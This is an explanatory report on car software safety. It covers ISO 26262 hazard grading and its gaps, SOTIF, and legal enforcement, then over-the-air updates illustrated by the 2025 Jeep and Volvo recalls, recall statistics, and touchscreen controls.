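The ratings are also only as accurate as the engineers' knowledge of the car. The General Motors engineers who did not connect the Cobalt's stalls with its airbags would probably have rated both severity and controllability too favourably, and adding up the ratings correctly would not have fixed that error.

*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assembled 3,000 hazard ratings from industrial projects, all concerning unwanted drive force. After a training phase, two safety engineers independently reviewed each case and agreed on about 90% of the entries. If disagreements were spread evenly and independently over each event's three ratings, the engineers would agree on all three for only 73% of events. Two teams starting from scratch might well differ more, because these engineers were reviewing analyses that experts had already completed.

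Wu and colleagues also gave the cases to nine AI language models, including GPT-5.5. The best scored 0.261 for the ASIL, on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each grade equal weight. Misjudging controllability was a major cause of the errors. When the models had to write out their reasoning first, the share of ASIL A, B and C cases that they wrongly graded QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. Newer models may do better, but a carmaker that used these to speed up its hazard analysis would have missed many functions that needed special care.

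*Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* notes that ratings vary between experts, and even when the same expert repeats the exercise. It concludes that engineers should rate pessimistically, and the standard also calls for caution when in doubt. But the company assigns the grade itself, and it has a financial reason to choose a lower one because a higher grade means more work.

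### Developing and checking to the grade

Every hazardous event with an ASIL gets a safety goal with the same grade. For the motorway example, the goal might be that the car must not suddenly lose drive power while moving. The functional safety concept then describes how the item will detect a fault, what safe state it will enter and how quickly, and how it will warn the driver.

Safety goals can conflict. Cutting power to a motor that accelerates by itself removes one hazard, but on a motorway the sudden loss of power creates another. Engineers can instead reduce the power gradually and show a warning, so that the driver has time to leave the lane. They have to work out such compromises for each item, because the standard prescribes the process and not the design.

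The grade then applies to the hardware and software that serve the safety goal. For hardware that serves an ASIL D goal, the usual target is fewer than one dangerous random failure per 100 million hours of operation. In a fleet of a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year, that would allow about three failures a year. Software has no equivalent target, because it does not wear out. A programming mistake is present in every car that has the same version, and the standard's rules on design, review and testing are meant to prevent such mistakes. At ASIL D, for example, it highly recommends tests that show how each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. A company may use another method if it can justify the choice.

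Finally, people who did not do the work must review important documents such as the hazard analysis and the safety case, audit the process, and assess whether the item has achieved functional safety. At ASIL D, the assessor must be independent of the developing department in management, resources and authority over the release. The assessor may still work for the same company, and no public authority has to sign off on the work.

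How well this works depends on the company. David Ward, head of functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, writes in *Developments in ISO 26262* (2024) that the principles are widely accepted after nearly 20 years of use, but he also sees "tick box" mentalities in how companies apply them. A company can produce every required document and still choose the ratings that suit its launch date. The documents do at least record who chose the ratings, whereas General Motors' engineers largely avoided leaving such a record.

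### A wiper control that works perfectly

Suppose a driver can change the wiper speed only through a control three menus deep on the centre screen. When heavy rain starts on a motorway, the driver has to look down and find the control. The wipers speed up as soon as the driver touches it, but by then the car has travelled a long way while the driver was looking at the screen.

A hazard analysis of this touchscreen wiper control has to start from a malfunction, but there was none, because the screen registered every touch, the program sent the right command and the wipers responded correctly. Without a malfunction there is no hazardous event to rate, so there is no ASIL, no safety goal and no requirement to test how long drivers look away from the road. The standard explicitly excludes this case from its scope with the words "does not address the nominal performance" of electrical and electronic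 systems.

If a software fault had stopped the wipers in the same rain, the driver might also have lost sight of the road, but the standard would have applied in full. The ratings of S3 for a high-speed crash, E3 for heavy rain and C2 for a driver who can slow down and pull over add up to 8, which is ASIL B.

A careful team could still account for the menu indirectly in its analysis. If the driver needs a control to deal with some other malfunction, and that control is hard to reach, the malfunction is less controllable and may deserve a higher grade. For example, a sudden loss of power could be less controllable if the hazard-light switch has been moved into a menu. But this helps only with controls that drivers need after a fault, and only if someone notices the connection.

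### Entertainment and braking on one computer

Entertainment software usually carries the grade QM, because its failure doesn't injure anyone. The carmaker can therefore use software written for phones or apps from outside developers, and change them often. But a central computer may run entertainment software alongside the braking program, an arrangement engineers call mixed criticality.

If programs with different grades share a computer, the standard by default requires the company to develop all of them to the highest grade present. The company can avoid this by demonstrating "freedom from interference", meaning that no failure in one program can spread to another and violate a safety requirement. A faulty music player could interfere with the braking program in three main ways. It might overwrite memory that the braking program uses, occupy the processor so long that the braking program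 misses its deadline, or send false or excessive messages over the network.

Engineers have a defence against each:

- Partitions divide the computer's memory and processing time. The hardware blocks a program that tries to write outside its own area, and a scheduler guarantees the braking program its share of each cycle.
- A hypervisor is a layer of software that runs several operating systems on one machine, each as if it had the computer to itself. The entertainment system can crash and restart while the one next to it carries on.
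- A gateway sits between two networks and passes on only the messages that it has been set up to allow. Counters and checksums let the receiver notice when a message is missing, repeated or corrupted.

The hypervisor needs at least the highest grade among the programs it separates, since otherwise the most critical program would depend on a less reliable layer. The separation is also hard to demonstrate. For example, two programs in different partitions may still compete for the same memory bus, so one can slow the other without touching its data. Liotou and colleagues warn that the partitions and proofs add considerable complexity and limit the flexibility that software-defined vehicles are meant to provide.

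A related technique, ASIL decomposition, lets engineers meet an ASIL D requirement with two independent elements of ASIL B. Two control units from different suppliers are more plausibly independent than two programs that share a power supply, a clock and a chip. Part 9 of the standard covers both techniques, along with the analysis of common-cause failures.

Ward identifies a more basic difficulty in deciding what the "item" is when one central computer runs many functions. The standard was written for self-contained systems such as braking or steering. If engineers draw the boundary around a single function, they may miss what it shares with the others. If they draw it around the whole computer, every small change concerns every safety goal.

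Freedom from interference also does not improve the entertainment software itself. If the same screen shows the reversing camera, the carmaker has to either separate the program that draws the camera image from the music player or develop both to ASIL B. A QM grade that was right for the screen five years ago may be wrong today because of functions the carmaker has since added.

Carmakers also want to use large existing programs such as Linux, whose developers did not follow the standard. The standard's older procedure for approving ready-made software is suited to small components with a clear specification. ELISA's *ISO-PAS 8926 Overview and ISO 26262 3rd ed. Activity Planning* (2023), from a Linux Foundation project, reports that ISO members had approved a separate document for complex pre-existing software. The company must still show that the program meets its safety requirements at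 the assigned grade, and millions of satisfied users elsewhere are not enough evidence of that.

### Changing software after release

Liotou and colleagues write that the standard sets no process that anyone claiming compliance must follow to re-certify safety claims after a car is in use. They conclude that this leaves a gap for over-the-air updates, and that UN Regulation No. 156, on managing software updates, only partly closes it.

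The requirements for change management and configuration management in Part 8 of ISO (2018) still apply after the first car is sold. A change begins with a request that identifies the software and gives the reason. Engineers then carry out an impact analysis to establish what else the change affects and which earlier analyses and tests they must repeat. Authorised people accept or reject the request, and the company records what it did. If the change affects a safety-related function, the company must also update the confirmation reviews and the safety assessment before the release. An engineer who changes the braking software two years after the first sale and sends it to the fleet without an impact analysis has broken the standard.

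The word "re-certifying" is also misleading. ISO 26262 doesn't require a certificate, so an authority has nothing to renew.

Liotou and colleagues are more convincing on their broader point, that the standard comes from a time when functions hardly changed after production. It does not set a minimum time for testing an update or require a company to try it on a few cars first. It also gives little help with a fleet that has thousands of combinations of hardware and software. Its protection depends on the impact analysis. If an engineer wrongly concludes that a new version of the screen software can't affect the reversing camera, the standard doesn't require the engineer to test the camera again. Engineers have to make this judgement more often when updates are smaller and more frequent.

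A companion standard, ISO 24089 (*Road vehicles — Software update engineering*, 2023), covers some of what is missing. It has requirements for preparing update packages, running update campaigns and managing the servers behind them, but doesn't prescribe particular tools or technologies.

### The third edition

ISO is revising ISO 26262, and Ward gave the last quarter of 2027 as the likely publication date for the new edition. On 14 October 2026, ISO opened a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 10, which contains only explanations and guidance (ISO, 2026). In June, Part 7, which covers production, operation and service, was still at the earlier working-draft stage.

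The contents of Version 3 of ISO 26262 could change before publication. *Road vehicles*, a project entry from the German standards body DIN, gives Part 3 the new title "Product development at the item level", which suggests that the standard will keep the concept of an item as cars move to central computers. *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024), from the safety consultancy UL, predicted additions on artificial intelligence, but it came out before formal drafting began.

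The scope statements of the drafts for Parts 7 and 10 still exclude nominal performance, so the standard would still not cover the wiper menu. They also exempt systems already under development on the publication date. Because cars take years to develop and then stay in use for many more, vehicles designed under the 2018 edition will be on the road into the 2040s.

### What SOTIF adds

ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. It covers hazards from a system that works as designed but isn't good enough for the situation, and from misuse the maker could reasonably foresee.

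The Tempe crash shows how SOTIF differs from ISO 26262. No sensor broke, no program crashed, and the software did what Uber's engineers had written it to do, so a search for malfunctions would have found little to analyse. Under SOTIF, engineers would look for "triggering conditions", circumstances that expose a weakness in the design, such as a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

Engineers classify driving scenarios as known or unknown, and as hazardous or harmless. They test the known hazardous scenarios and improve the system or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They have to search for the unknown ones by driving long distances, simulating rare events and studying what happens to cars in use. They can never prove the search is complete, so the maker needs a justified rule for when to stop.

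Foreseeable misuse includes looking away from the road because the driver assistance seems able to manage alone. The carmaker must design against this. The standard does not cover deliberate abuse, such as fixing a weight to the steering wheel to imitate a hand.

SOTIF (ISO 21448) has no grades of its own. *Risk Management Core* (2023) finds that the standard mostly refers to ISO 26262 to evaluate risk, so the arguments over severity, exposure and controllability apply to it too. Separate documents, ISO/PAS 8800 for artificial intelligence and UL 4600 for autonomous vehicles, cover systems that learn their behaviour from data.

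SOTIF usually does not cover the wiper menu. Its scope is limited to functions that need an accurate picture of the surroundings and get it from complex sensors and algorithms, such as emergency braking and lane keeping. The standard would arguably apply if a camera controlled the wipers and misjudged the rain, but a menu that the driver operates by hand has no such sensor. A company may still use SOTIF's methods on the menu, but does not have to do so to comply.

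### The remaining gaps

Ward divides the causes of unsafe behaviour into malfunctions, intended behaviour and malicious action, each with its own standard. The cybersecurity standard ISO/SAE 21434 covers malicious action. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity and the development of software-defined vehicles* points out that a car can satisfy ISO 26262 and still be highly vulnerable to attack. Some everyday problems don't fit any of these three categories.

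| Problem | Which standard applies? |
|---|---|
| A fault in the control unit weakens the brakes. | ISO 26262 |
| Automatic braking works as designed but does not recognise a pedestrian. | ISO 21448 |
| An attacker sends false commands to the brakes. | ISO/SAE 21434 |
| A defective battery cell catches fire although the electronics work correctly. | None of the three |
| The driver searches the menus for the wiper control. | Usually none of the three |
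| The maker sells a record of where the owner has driven. | None of the three |

ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 address physical injury and damage to health. A car that records its owner's location and sends it to the maker, which sells it to an insurer, has not malfunctioned or injured anyone in this sense. Neither standard limits what data the maker may collect, how long it may keep the data or who may buy it. Nor does either standard restrict subscriptions for heated seats. ISO/SAE 21434 can require the maker to protect the data from theft, but it does not stop the maker from selling it.

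ISO 26262 also applies only to systems in series-production vehicles. It does not cover prototypes that companies test on public roads, as Uber did, although the people who share the road with them face the same dangers.

These limits are deliberate. A standard that covered privacy, fires, pricing and menu design as well as brake software would need different experts and might cover all of them badly. But customers and managers may take "developed to ISO 26262" to mean the car is safe in every respect, when the phrase may apply to only one function and one kind of danger.

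### How a voluntary standard gets its force

No US federal law requires carmakers to follow ISO 26262, and it is not one of the federal standards to which they certify their own vehicles. In April 2012 NHTSA proposed to apply its accelerator rules explicitly to electronic throttles, but seven years later it had not adopted the change. In *Automotive Electronic Control Systems Safety and Security* (2014), NHTSA reported on whether vehicle electronics needed safety standards and asked for public comments.

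The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, called ISO 26262 voluntary when it was still a final draft. They noted that carmakers already had much to lose from lawsuits, warranty claims and damage to their brands. Those pressures act mostly after something has gone wrong, and they are weaker when nobody can trace a crash to the software.

Contracts bind suppliers more directly. Part 8 of the standard sets requirements for work shared between companies, and a carmaker and its supplier normally sign an agreement on who will do each analysis, test and review. A supplier that promises an ASIL B camera system and skips the required work is in breach of contract, whatever the law says about the standard. The same applies to technology companies that have never built a car, if the carmaker asks for an ASIL grade. If the carmaker orders the software as QM, the contract adds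 none of these duties.

An injured person's lawyers can ask in court why a company did not follow a practice that the rest of its industry accepts. A US jury may treat the departure as evidence of negligence, though not as proof. Compliance helps the company's defence but does not guarantee its success, since a car can meet the standard and still have a defect. The company has the same duty to recall a defective car whether or not it followed the standard. Because the standard requires so much documentation, the plaintiff's lawyers may find the company's ratings, including a C1 controllability rating that nobody tested.

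Type approval gives the standard more force in Europe and other places that use the UN vehicle regulations. The regulations on brakes and steering require the maker to explain to the approval authority how its electronic controls stay safe when they fail. Makers usually do this with an analysis under ISO 26262. The UN regulation on automated lane keeping also calls for assessors who are competent in both ISO 26262 and SOTIF. An authority that is not convinced by the explanation can refuse approval before the car goes on sale, a power no one has in the United States.

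## What happens when a car's software is changed after sale?

A carmaker that can change a car's software after sale can repair a dangerous fault in most of a fleet within a month, but it can also introduce one. In 2025, a Volvo software update meant to repair rear-view cameras created a fault in thousands of cars that could make them lose all braking on a long descent. Later that year, Volvo removed the fault with an over-the-air update.

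The larger worry is that a company has less reason to finish its software before release if repairs cost almost nothing. This is plausible, but recall figures do not yet show whether companies are releasing less finished software, because cheap repairs also make them more willing to admit small faults.

### From the maker's server to the car

The maker first has to work out which software each car needs. Two cars of the same model may contain different control units, and each unit may run a different software version. Ten control units with three possible versions each give 3^10, or 59,049, combinations. *Safety Analysis of CPSs Over-the-air Updates* (2026), a paper on choosing which tests to repeat before an update, states that engineers cannot analyse so many configurations by hand. According to the same paper, BMW has sent updates to more than 10 million vehicles.

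A common solution is a table listing the software versions that fit each control unit. *An OpenSource CI/CD Pipeline for Variant-Rich Software-Defined Vehicles* (2025) describes a laboratory trial with two vehicle variants, in which small circuit boards stood in for the control units. The update system used the table to build a separate package for each variant, and each variant installed the right one. Both also returned to their earlier software on command. The trial shows that the matching works, but not that the new software would drive a car safely.

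Before sending a package, the maker calculates its hash, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit of the file, and signs the hash with a secret key. The car holds a matching public key, which lets it check the signature but not forge one. It calculates the hash again and rejects the package if the two hashes don't match. Signing keeps out attackers as long as they cannot steal the secret key, but it proves only that the file came from the maker, and the program inside may still be faulty.

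The car downloads the package in the background. Many car computers then install it using a method that *Secure User-friendly Blockchain Modular Wallet Design Using Android & OP-TEE* (2025) describes for Android phones. The memory has two partitions, A and B, each large enough for a full copy of the system. While the device runs from A, it writes the new version to B. It then restarts from B, and if that fails, it goes back to A, which still holds the old version. The owner only has to wait for the restart. A small control unit may not have room for a second copy, so the car has to stay parked while the new program overwrites the old one.

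Automatic rollback of this kind handles software that fails to start, but not software that starts normally and malfunctions an hour later on a motorway. In that case, someone has to notice the problem and order the rollback, which is harder if several control units were updated together and the old version of one no longer works with the new version of another.

The usual protection against such faults is a staged release. The maker sends the update to perhaps 1% of the cars, watches them for some days, and continues only if nothing goes wrong. If a fault shows itself in a share p of cars during the trial, the chance that at least one of n trial cars shows it is

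1 − (1 − p)^n

If an update goes first to 250 cars, there is a 92% chance that at least one of them will show a fault that appears in one car in 100, but only a 5% chance for a fault that appears in one car in 5,000. A staged release is therefore likely to miss rare faults, even deadly ones.

### The Jeep update of October 2025

On Friday 10 October 2025, Jeep released a software update for the telematics module of the Wrangler 4xe, a plug-in hybrid. This module connects the car to the mobile network. According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V710* (2025), which Jeep's manufacturer, FCA US, filed with NHTSA, the updated module could fail to communicate fully with the hybrid control processor, which could make the processor reset. If the processor reset while the car was being driven, the car lost drive power without warning.

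The next day a Jeep representative asked owners on an internet forum not to install the update, as WardsAuto reports. Jeep soon withdrew it, but many cars already had it. By Tuesday 14 October NHTSA had received more than 200 complaints and called the company, whose safety office opened an investigation the same day. FCA US decided on 16 October that the cars had a safety defect, and recalled 24,238 of them the next day. It knew of no crashes or injuries.

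A week from release to recall is very fast compared with the decade General Motors took to recall cars over its ignition switch. The company also stopped the resets before the recall by changing a setting on its own servers, which NHTSA records as a "backend policy", so no owner had to visit a workshop for that fix. But the fix is worrying, because if a server setting could stop the resets, the drive system probably depended on the telematics module's communication with the outside world.

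Hurd (2025) reports in *Jeep Issues Emergency Recall for OTA-Bricked Wrangler 4xes* that returning to the old software also fixed the fault, and that the update had not been repairing anything critical. But FCA US told owners in a letter, *Important Safety Recall*, that it had no final remedy, and the recall was still on NHTSA's list of recalls without one in February 2026.

The Jeep case is an example of the interference that ISO 26262 is meant to prevent. FCA US had reason to look closely for it, because in 2022 it had already recalled almost 63,000 Wrangler 4xes over a software fault that could shut down the engine.

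### The Volvo camera repair that affected the brakes

In hybrid and electric Volvos, the motor can slow the car and charge the battery when the driver lifts off the accelerator. Volvo calls this setting B mode in its hybrids and One Pedal Drive in its electric cars. A driver going downhill may not need the brake pedal for minutes.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V392* (2025), if a car with the faulty software coasted downhill in one of these modes for at least 90 seconds and the driver did not touch the brake pedal, pressing it afterwards could produce no brake pressure. The driver got no warning of the fault. NHTSA's public warning gave the coasting time as 100 seconds. At 50 km/h, a car covers 1.25 kilometres in 90 seconds, so the fault needed a long hill.

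Volvo received the first report of the symptom on 13 May 2025 and reproduced it in tests on 11 June. It knew of three accidents, none with injuries. On 12 June it began telling dealers to hold back affected cars and prepared a warning to owners through its phone app. Volvo Car USA's *Recall R10329* (2025) shows that it had no repair ready at that point. Volvo released the corrected software on 16 June. The recall covered 11,469 cars in the United States and 1,986 in Canada.

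NHTSA traced the brake fault to the remedy for an earlier recall of 413,151 Volvos whose screens might not show the rear-view camera image. Far fewer cars had the brake fault because it depended on the software in the brake control module. Volvo Car USA's *Recall R10329 BCM2 Software* (2025) limits the fault to certain cars from model years 2025 and 2026, and older cars in which a workshop had replaced that module. The camera remedy cannot have been the only source of the fault, because the brake recall includes cars from model years 2020 and 2026, while the camera recall covered only 2021 to 2025.

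Accounts differ on how the faulty version reached cars. NHTSA's warning describes the camera remedy as "over-the-air". But Volvo Car USA's *Recall R10320 WAM Upgrade* (2025), a dealer bulletin dated 1 May, identifies the remedy as version 3.5.14, tells dealers to install it with the workshop tool and asks owners to make an appointment. Volvo Cars' release notes, *Software Updates*, date that version to 22 April and describe it as available only in workshops. Dnistran (2025), in *Volvo Recalls 14,000 EVs And PHEVs Because Their Brakes Might Fail*, reports the same.

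The release notes are imperfect evidence, because they also list the brake repair, version 3.6.4, as available only in workshops, while Volvo told its dealers that affected cars would receive it over the air that week. But the dealer bulletin independently supports the notes on 3.5.14. NHTSA's wording probably comes from the camera recall as a whole, which AutoSoftToday's *Rearview Camera Image May Not Display/FMVSS 111* summarises as a repair by a dealer or over the air. Volvo announced that it would deliver a later version, 3.5.24, over the air from late June.

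The faulty Volvo software went out first through dealers, so the case is not an example of a careless over-the-air release. The danger came from changing how the brakes worked on cars already on the road, which can happen whether the software is installed over the air or by a mechanic using a cable.

It also came from bundling unrelated changes in one release. The release notes for 3.5.14 list a foot brake that feels less stiff after starting, along with changes to lane keeping and tyre-pressure monitoring. Owners who went to a dealer about a camera also had their brake software changed. Phone makers bundle changes too, because testing and distributing them together is cheaper. In a car, bundling makes an urgent repair depend on every other change being safe.

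### What testing might have caught

A regression test checks that what worked before a change still works after it. For the Jeep, the obvious test was to install the update on several Wranglers and drive them for a few days. One owner told Hurd that she could not leave her neighbourhood without losing power. Only some cars reset, and the recall report does not explain why, so a short test drive might have missed the fault. A longer trial would have had a good chance of catching it.

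A staged release would probably have worked too. Between 10 and 14 October, FCA US collected 235 customer, field and service records that might relate to the fault, about one for every 100 recalled cars. Some may concern the same car, and some came from outside the United States. At that rate, if the company had first updated 1% of the fleet, or 242 cars, it would have had roughly a 90% chance of receiving at least one record in the same period, before updating the other 24,000. It could have overlooked a single complaint, but it would not have had to rely on complaints if the cars had reported the resets automatically.

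The Volvo fault was much rarer. Three accidents among 13,455 North American cars in seven weeks is about one per 4,500 cars, and the true rate may be lower if some of the accidents happened elsewhere. A trial on 1% of the cars would have had about a 3% chance of including one of the three accidents.

Volvo's usual practice already resembles a staged release. It offers new software in workshops first and sends it over the air about three weeks later, and its *software release notes* show that it still did so in November 2026. The first report of the brake symptom arrived exactly 21 days after the release of 3.5.14, the day a three-week wait would have ended. Volvo needed another four weeks to reproduce the fault.

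A regression test could have found the brake fault if someone had thought of it. An engineer would select B mode, let the car coast downhill for two minutes without touching a pedal, and then brake. A test bench can simulate the hill. The car would also have needed the right brake module, because a 2022 car with its original module would have passed. The impact analysis that ISO 26262 requires matters most in cases like this. Volvo knew that the release changed the feel of the brake pedal, so it had a reason to repeat the braking tests in every driving mode and on every version of the module.

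### How many recalls end in an over-the-air repair?

Tesla carried out the first widely recognised over-the-air recall repair in the United States in 2014, according to AutoSoftToday's *Over-the-Air (OTA) Update Status* (2026). Ten years later GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that NHTSA officials were seeing a growing number of recalls that companies could repair this way. NHTSA (2026) gives the yearly totals in its report on 2025 recalls:

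| Recall year | Vehicles in all vehicle recalls | Vehicles in recalls with an over-the-air repair | Share | Of these, Teslas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28,879,609 | 1,964,505 | 7% | 11,728 |
| 2022 | 31,038,367 | 5,226,126 | 17% | 3,738,144 |
| 2023 | 34,826,172 | 2,681,425 | 8% | 2,569,151 |
| 2024 | 29,365,837 | 6,789,628 | 23% | 5,098,363 |
| 2025 | 29,262,623 | 4,404,887 | 15% | 679,242 |

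The totals rise and fall with a few very large recalls. Until 2024 they depended mostly on Tesla, except in 2021. In 2025 Ford had the largest total, 2,365,332.

These figures count the vehicles recalled, although NHTSA's heading describes them as "remedied" over the air. They include recalls in which only some cars get the repair this way, and cars whose owners never install it. They also count a car again each time it is recalled. Volvo's 2025 figure of 837,771 equals the 11,469 cars in the brake recall plus twice the 413,151 in the camera recall.

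The camera recall appears twice because its remedy failed. Volvo began investigating new complaints in July 2025, and in December it decided to recall the same cars again. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V908* (2026) states that cars with the old remedy need the new one, which Volvo planned for the end of March 2026. Counting those cars once reduces the 2025 total to 3.99 million. Other makers' figures may also count some cars more than once. For example, the three largest Tesla recalls of 2024 add up to 4.7 million vehicles, but the same car can belong to all three.

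### Do over-the-air repairs reach more cars?

NHTSA divides the number of repaired vehicles by the number recalled, after subtracting those that owners have exported, scrapped or lost to theft. It usually takes the figure from the fifth quarterly report. For all vehicle recalls issued in 2024, however the makers repaired them, average completion was 73.4%, compared with 67.0% for 2023 and 61.5% for 2021. The agency publishes no separate average for over-the-air repairs, but it does publish the progress of individual recalls:

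| Recall | Repair | Share of recalled cars repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Volvo, loss of braking, 2025 | Over the air or by a dealer | About 91% after one month, 99% by March 2026 |
| Volvo, brake-module error, 2023 | At least partly over the air | 99.9% by the end of 2025 |
| Volvo, rear-view camera, 2025 | By a dealer, later also over the air | 33% by June, 89% by September, 92% by December 2025 |
| Jeep Grand Cherokee hybrid, loss of drive power, 2025 | By a dealer | 57% by December 2025, 74% by March 2026 |

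The speed of the brake repair is the best evidence here for the benefit of changing a car's software after sale. About 1,000 of the 11,469 cars still lacked the repair on 15 July 2025, a month after its release. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V392* (2026) records that Volvo began formally notifying owners that day, so about nine in ten cars had the repair before the official letters could have prompted anyone. Each of the remaining 1,000 or so could still lose its brakes on a hill, and NHTSA issued a public warning to reach their owners.

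The Volvo camera recall and the Jeep Grand Cherokee recall both concern software in cars of similar age, from model years 2021 or 2022 onwards. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 25V282* (2026) shows that 89% of the Volvos had been repaired about three months after the first owner letters. AutoSoftToday's *Loss of Drive Power* confirms that the Jeeps had to go to a dealer, and NHTSA (2026) records 74% of them repaired after more than five months.

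In its *2025 annual recall completion rates*, NHTSA advises against comparing recalls or manufacturers because parts shortages and delays affect some of them. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) finds that the age of the cars, the manufacturer and the wait for a remedy best predict completion. Completion rates are about 80% if the remedy is ready within 60 days and about 50% if owners wait more than a year. If the oldest cars in a recall are no more than three years old, the rate is 84%, whatever the type of repair.

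A fair baseline for the newer Volvos is therefore closer to 84% than to 73.4%. Parts shortages also can't delay software, so some of its advantage comes from being ready sooner. But 99% is well above either baseline and would be hard to match with a dealer programme.

Owners can also refuse over-the-air updates. In November 2026, General Motors recalled more than 67,000 electric cars for a temporary loss of braking. Carter (2026) reports in *GM Recalls Over 67,000 Chevy Blazer EVs And Cadillac Lyriqs* that the company offered the repair over the air only to owners who had opted in to such updates. The others had to visit a dealer. An owner may have good reasons not to want the maker to change a car overnight, but refusing updates also delays urgent repairs.

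A high completion rate also measures only how many cars received the remedy. Volvo's camera recall had reached 92% completion when the company announced that all of those cars needed another remedy.

### Repairs that have to be repeated

The consultant Todd Warren tracks failed repairs on a website that draws on NHTSA's recall data. In AutoSoftToday's *2025 Automotive Software Recalls*, he counts 232 software recalls in 2025, covering 17.9 million vehicles. By his count, 31 of them (13.4%) repeated or replaced an earlier repair, and 42 (18%) offered an over-the-air remedy, up from 13% in 2023. He classes a remedy as over-the-air if its description contains "OTA" or "over the air".

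Warren's figures should be treated with caution. He puts software recalls at 15% of all recalls, but the 232 software recalls are 23% of the 997 recalls that NHTSA lists for the year. He gives 45 as the number of repeat recalls for the whole industry, including earlier attempts, and also as the number for Ford alone. His vehicle total must double-count the Volvos recalled over their cameras, as NHTSA's does. He also advises a firm that helps carmakers improve software quality, so he has an interest in finding that it is poor. He gives no repeat rate for mechanical repairs, so it is unclear whether the 13.4% rate for software is high.

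The evidence from individual cases is stronger. Ford recalled Escape and Bronco Sport cars five times between October 2022 and June 2025 because a cracked fuel injector could leak and start a fire. According to Warren, the early remedies changed only the software, which couldn't repair a crack, and the fifth, which covered 694,271 vehicles, added new injectors. Ford may have hoped that better detection would be enough, but a company can also be tempted to postpone replacing an expensive part when a software change is cheap. In February 2026, NHTSA still listed the fifth recall as having no available remedy.

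Warren attributes 42% of the failed repairs to software that did not address the underlying cause, and 18% to over-the-air updates that did not install properly or created new problems. One such update to the anti-lock brakes of Ford's Mustang Mach-E caused the brakes to lose power assistance. By these figures, the delivery method accounts for a minority of failures. More often, the engineers had misunderstood the fault, and a dealer would have installed the same wrong software.

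### Does easy patching lower the quality of releases?

Warren suspects that companies release software without enough testing because over-the-air updates are so convenient. In *Over-the-air car updates are fine*, Hyde accepts the updates but would rather have a car that is right the first time.

Over-the-air repairs can weaken a carmaker's financial reason to test software for longer. Warren estimates that a recall costs $100 to $150 per visit in dealer labour and $2 to $5 for each letter to an owner. Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of a recall from 10% to 5% for a model with 400,000 cars on the road. If dealers do the repairs at $125 a car, a recall costs $50 million, and the extra month saves the company $2.5 million on average. If the repair goes over the air and the company pays only $3 a car for letters, a recall costs $1.2 million, and the extra month saves an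 average of $60,000, which is less than the cost of a team of test engineers.

The odds are invented, and the calculation leaves out lawsuits, lost sales and injured people, which for a brake fault could easily outweigh the cost of the repair. The argument is therefore stronger for faults that annoy drivers or add a small risk, such as a camera image that appears late, than for the faults most likely to kill.

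Cheap repair also has the opposite effect. A company that can fix a fault for a few dollars a car has less reason to argue over whether the repair is worth the price, as General Motors' engineers did with the ignition switch, or to avoid the word "defect".

Volvo received its first report of a missing camera image in April 2021, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25V-282* (2025). Its cars could receive updates over the air, but the company opened the investigation that led to a recall only after a meeting with NHTSA in March 2025. On 27 March it promised the agency a repair. Volvo released software version 3.5.14 26 days later, before it had formally completed its investigation. The update did not permanently fix the camera fault, and it introduced a brake fault.

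Volvo appears to have rushed the release, but it may have done so because of pressure from the regulator after four years of delay, rather than out of a habit of releasing early. No public document shows how long Volvo tested the version or whether anyone objected to its release. The Jeep update is closer to what critics describe, since it was not urgent and went to thousands of cars within a day or so, but it is only one case.

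### More defects or easier recalls?

A growing number of over-the-air recalls could mean that cars contain more faults, that companies now recall cars for faults they would once have ignored, or that more cars can receive updates. The total number of vehicle recalls was lower in 2025 (891) than in 2021 (987). Regulators also affect the count. NHTSA classed 102 vehicle recalls in 2025 as influenced by its own work, up from 40 in 2024.

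NHTSA's over-the-air table cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations because it records how a company repairs a fault, not what caused it. The table shows zero for FCA US in 2025, even though the company disabled Jeeps with an over-the-air update that October. It shows 837,771 for Volvo, most of them for a camera fault that the cars had when they left the factory.

Other evidence would distinguish them better:

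| Measure | If software is getting worse | If recalls are getting easier |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunctions and injuries per million miles driven | Rise | Stay level or fall |
| Complaints a company receives before it recalls a car | Stay level or rise | Fall |
| Share of recalls for faults that an earlier update introduced | Rises | Stays level |

Complaints are the easiest of these to obtain but the least reliable, because news coverage produces more of them, as NASA found in the Toyota inquiry. Malfunctions recorded by the cars would be better. To use them, researchers would need a dated history of each car's software changes, so that they could compare the weeks before and after an update. They could also compare cars of the same age and model that received the update at different times, as happens in a staged release.

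Testing the incentive argument requires evidence from inside the companies. If easy patching lowers quality, carmakers should have started releasing software sooner after finishing it, and with more known faults, once they could update their cars. They hold both figures in their development records.

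## Are screens, voice assistants and electronic door handles less safe than mechanical controls?

Owners mostly use a car's software through its touchscreen, which has replaced many of the knobs and buttons of older cars. Experiments consistently find that people drive worse while using one. Whether a touchscreen is worse than the buttons it replaced depends on the design of each, and in track tests the best touchscreens did better than some button-based dashboards. There is little evidence on how many crashes the change has caused. Electronic door handles are a clearer danger, because they can fail when someone has to get out of a wrecked car.

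### Why carmakers moved the controls

Carmakers moved controls onto screens partly to save money. They have to design and manufacture each button and keep spares for years, but adding a function to a screen that is already there for the map costs very little. Designers also wanted the clean look of phones and tablets. *Physical buttons outperform touchscreens in new cars, test finds* (2022), a test by the Swedish car magazine Vi Bilägare, gives both reasons and adds that carmakers can update a screen over time. They can also rearrange a screen until shortly before launch, whereas they have to decide where a button goes before ordering the moulds for the dashboard.

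Touchscreens first appeared in dashboards in the 1980s (Haghani, 2026, *Yes, those big touchscreens in cars are dangerous*), but recent cars put far more functions on them. Tesla helped start this trend with its Model S in 2012.

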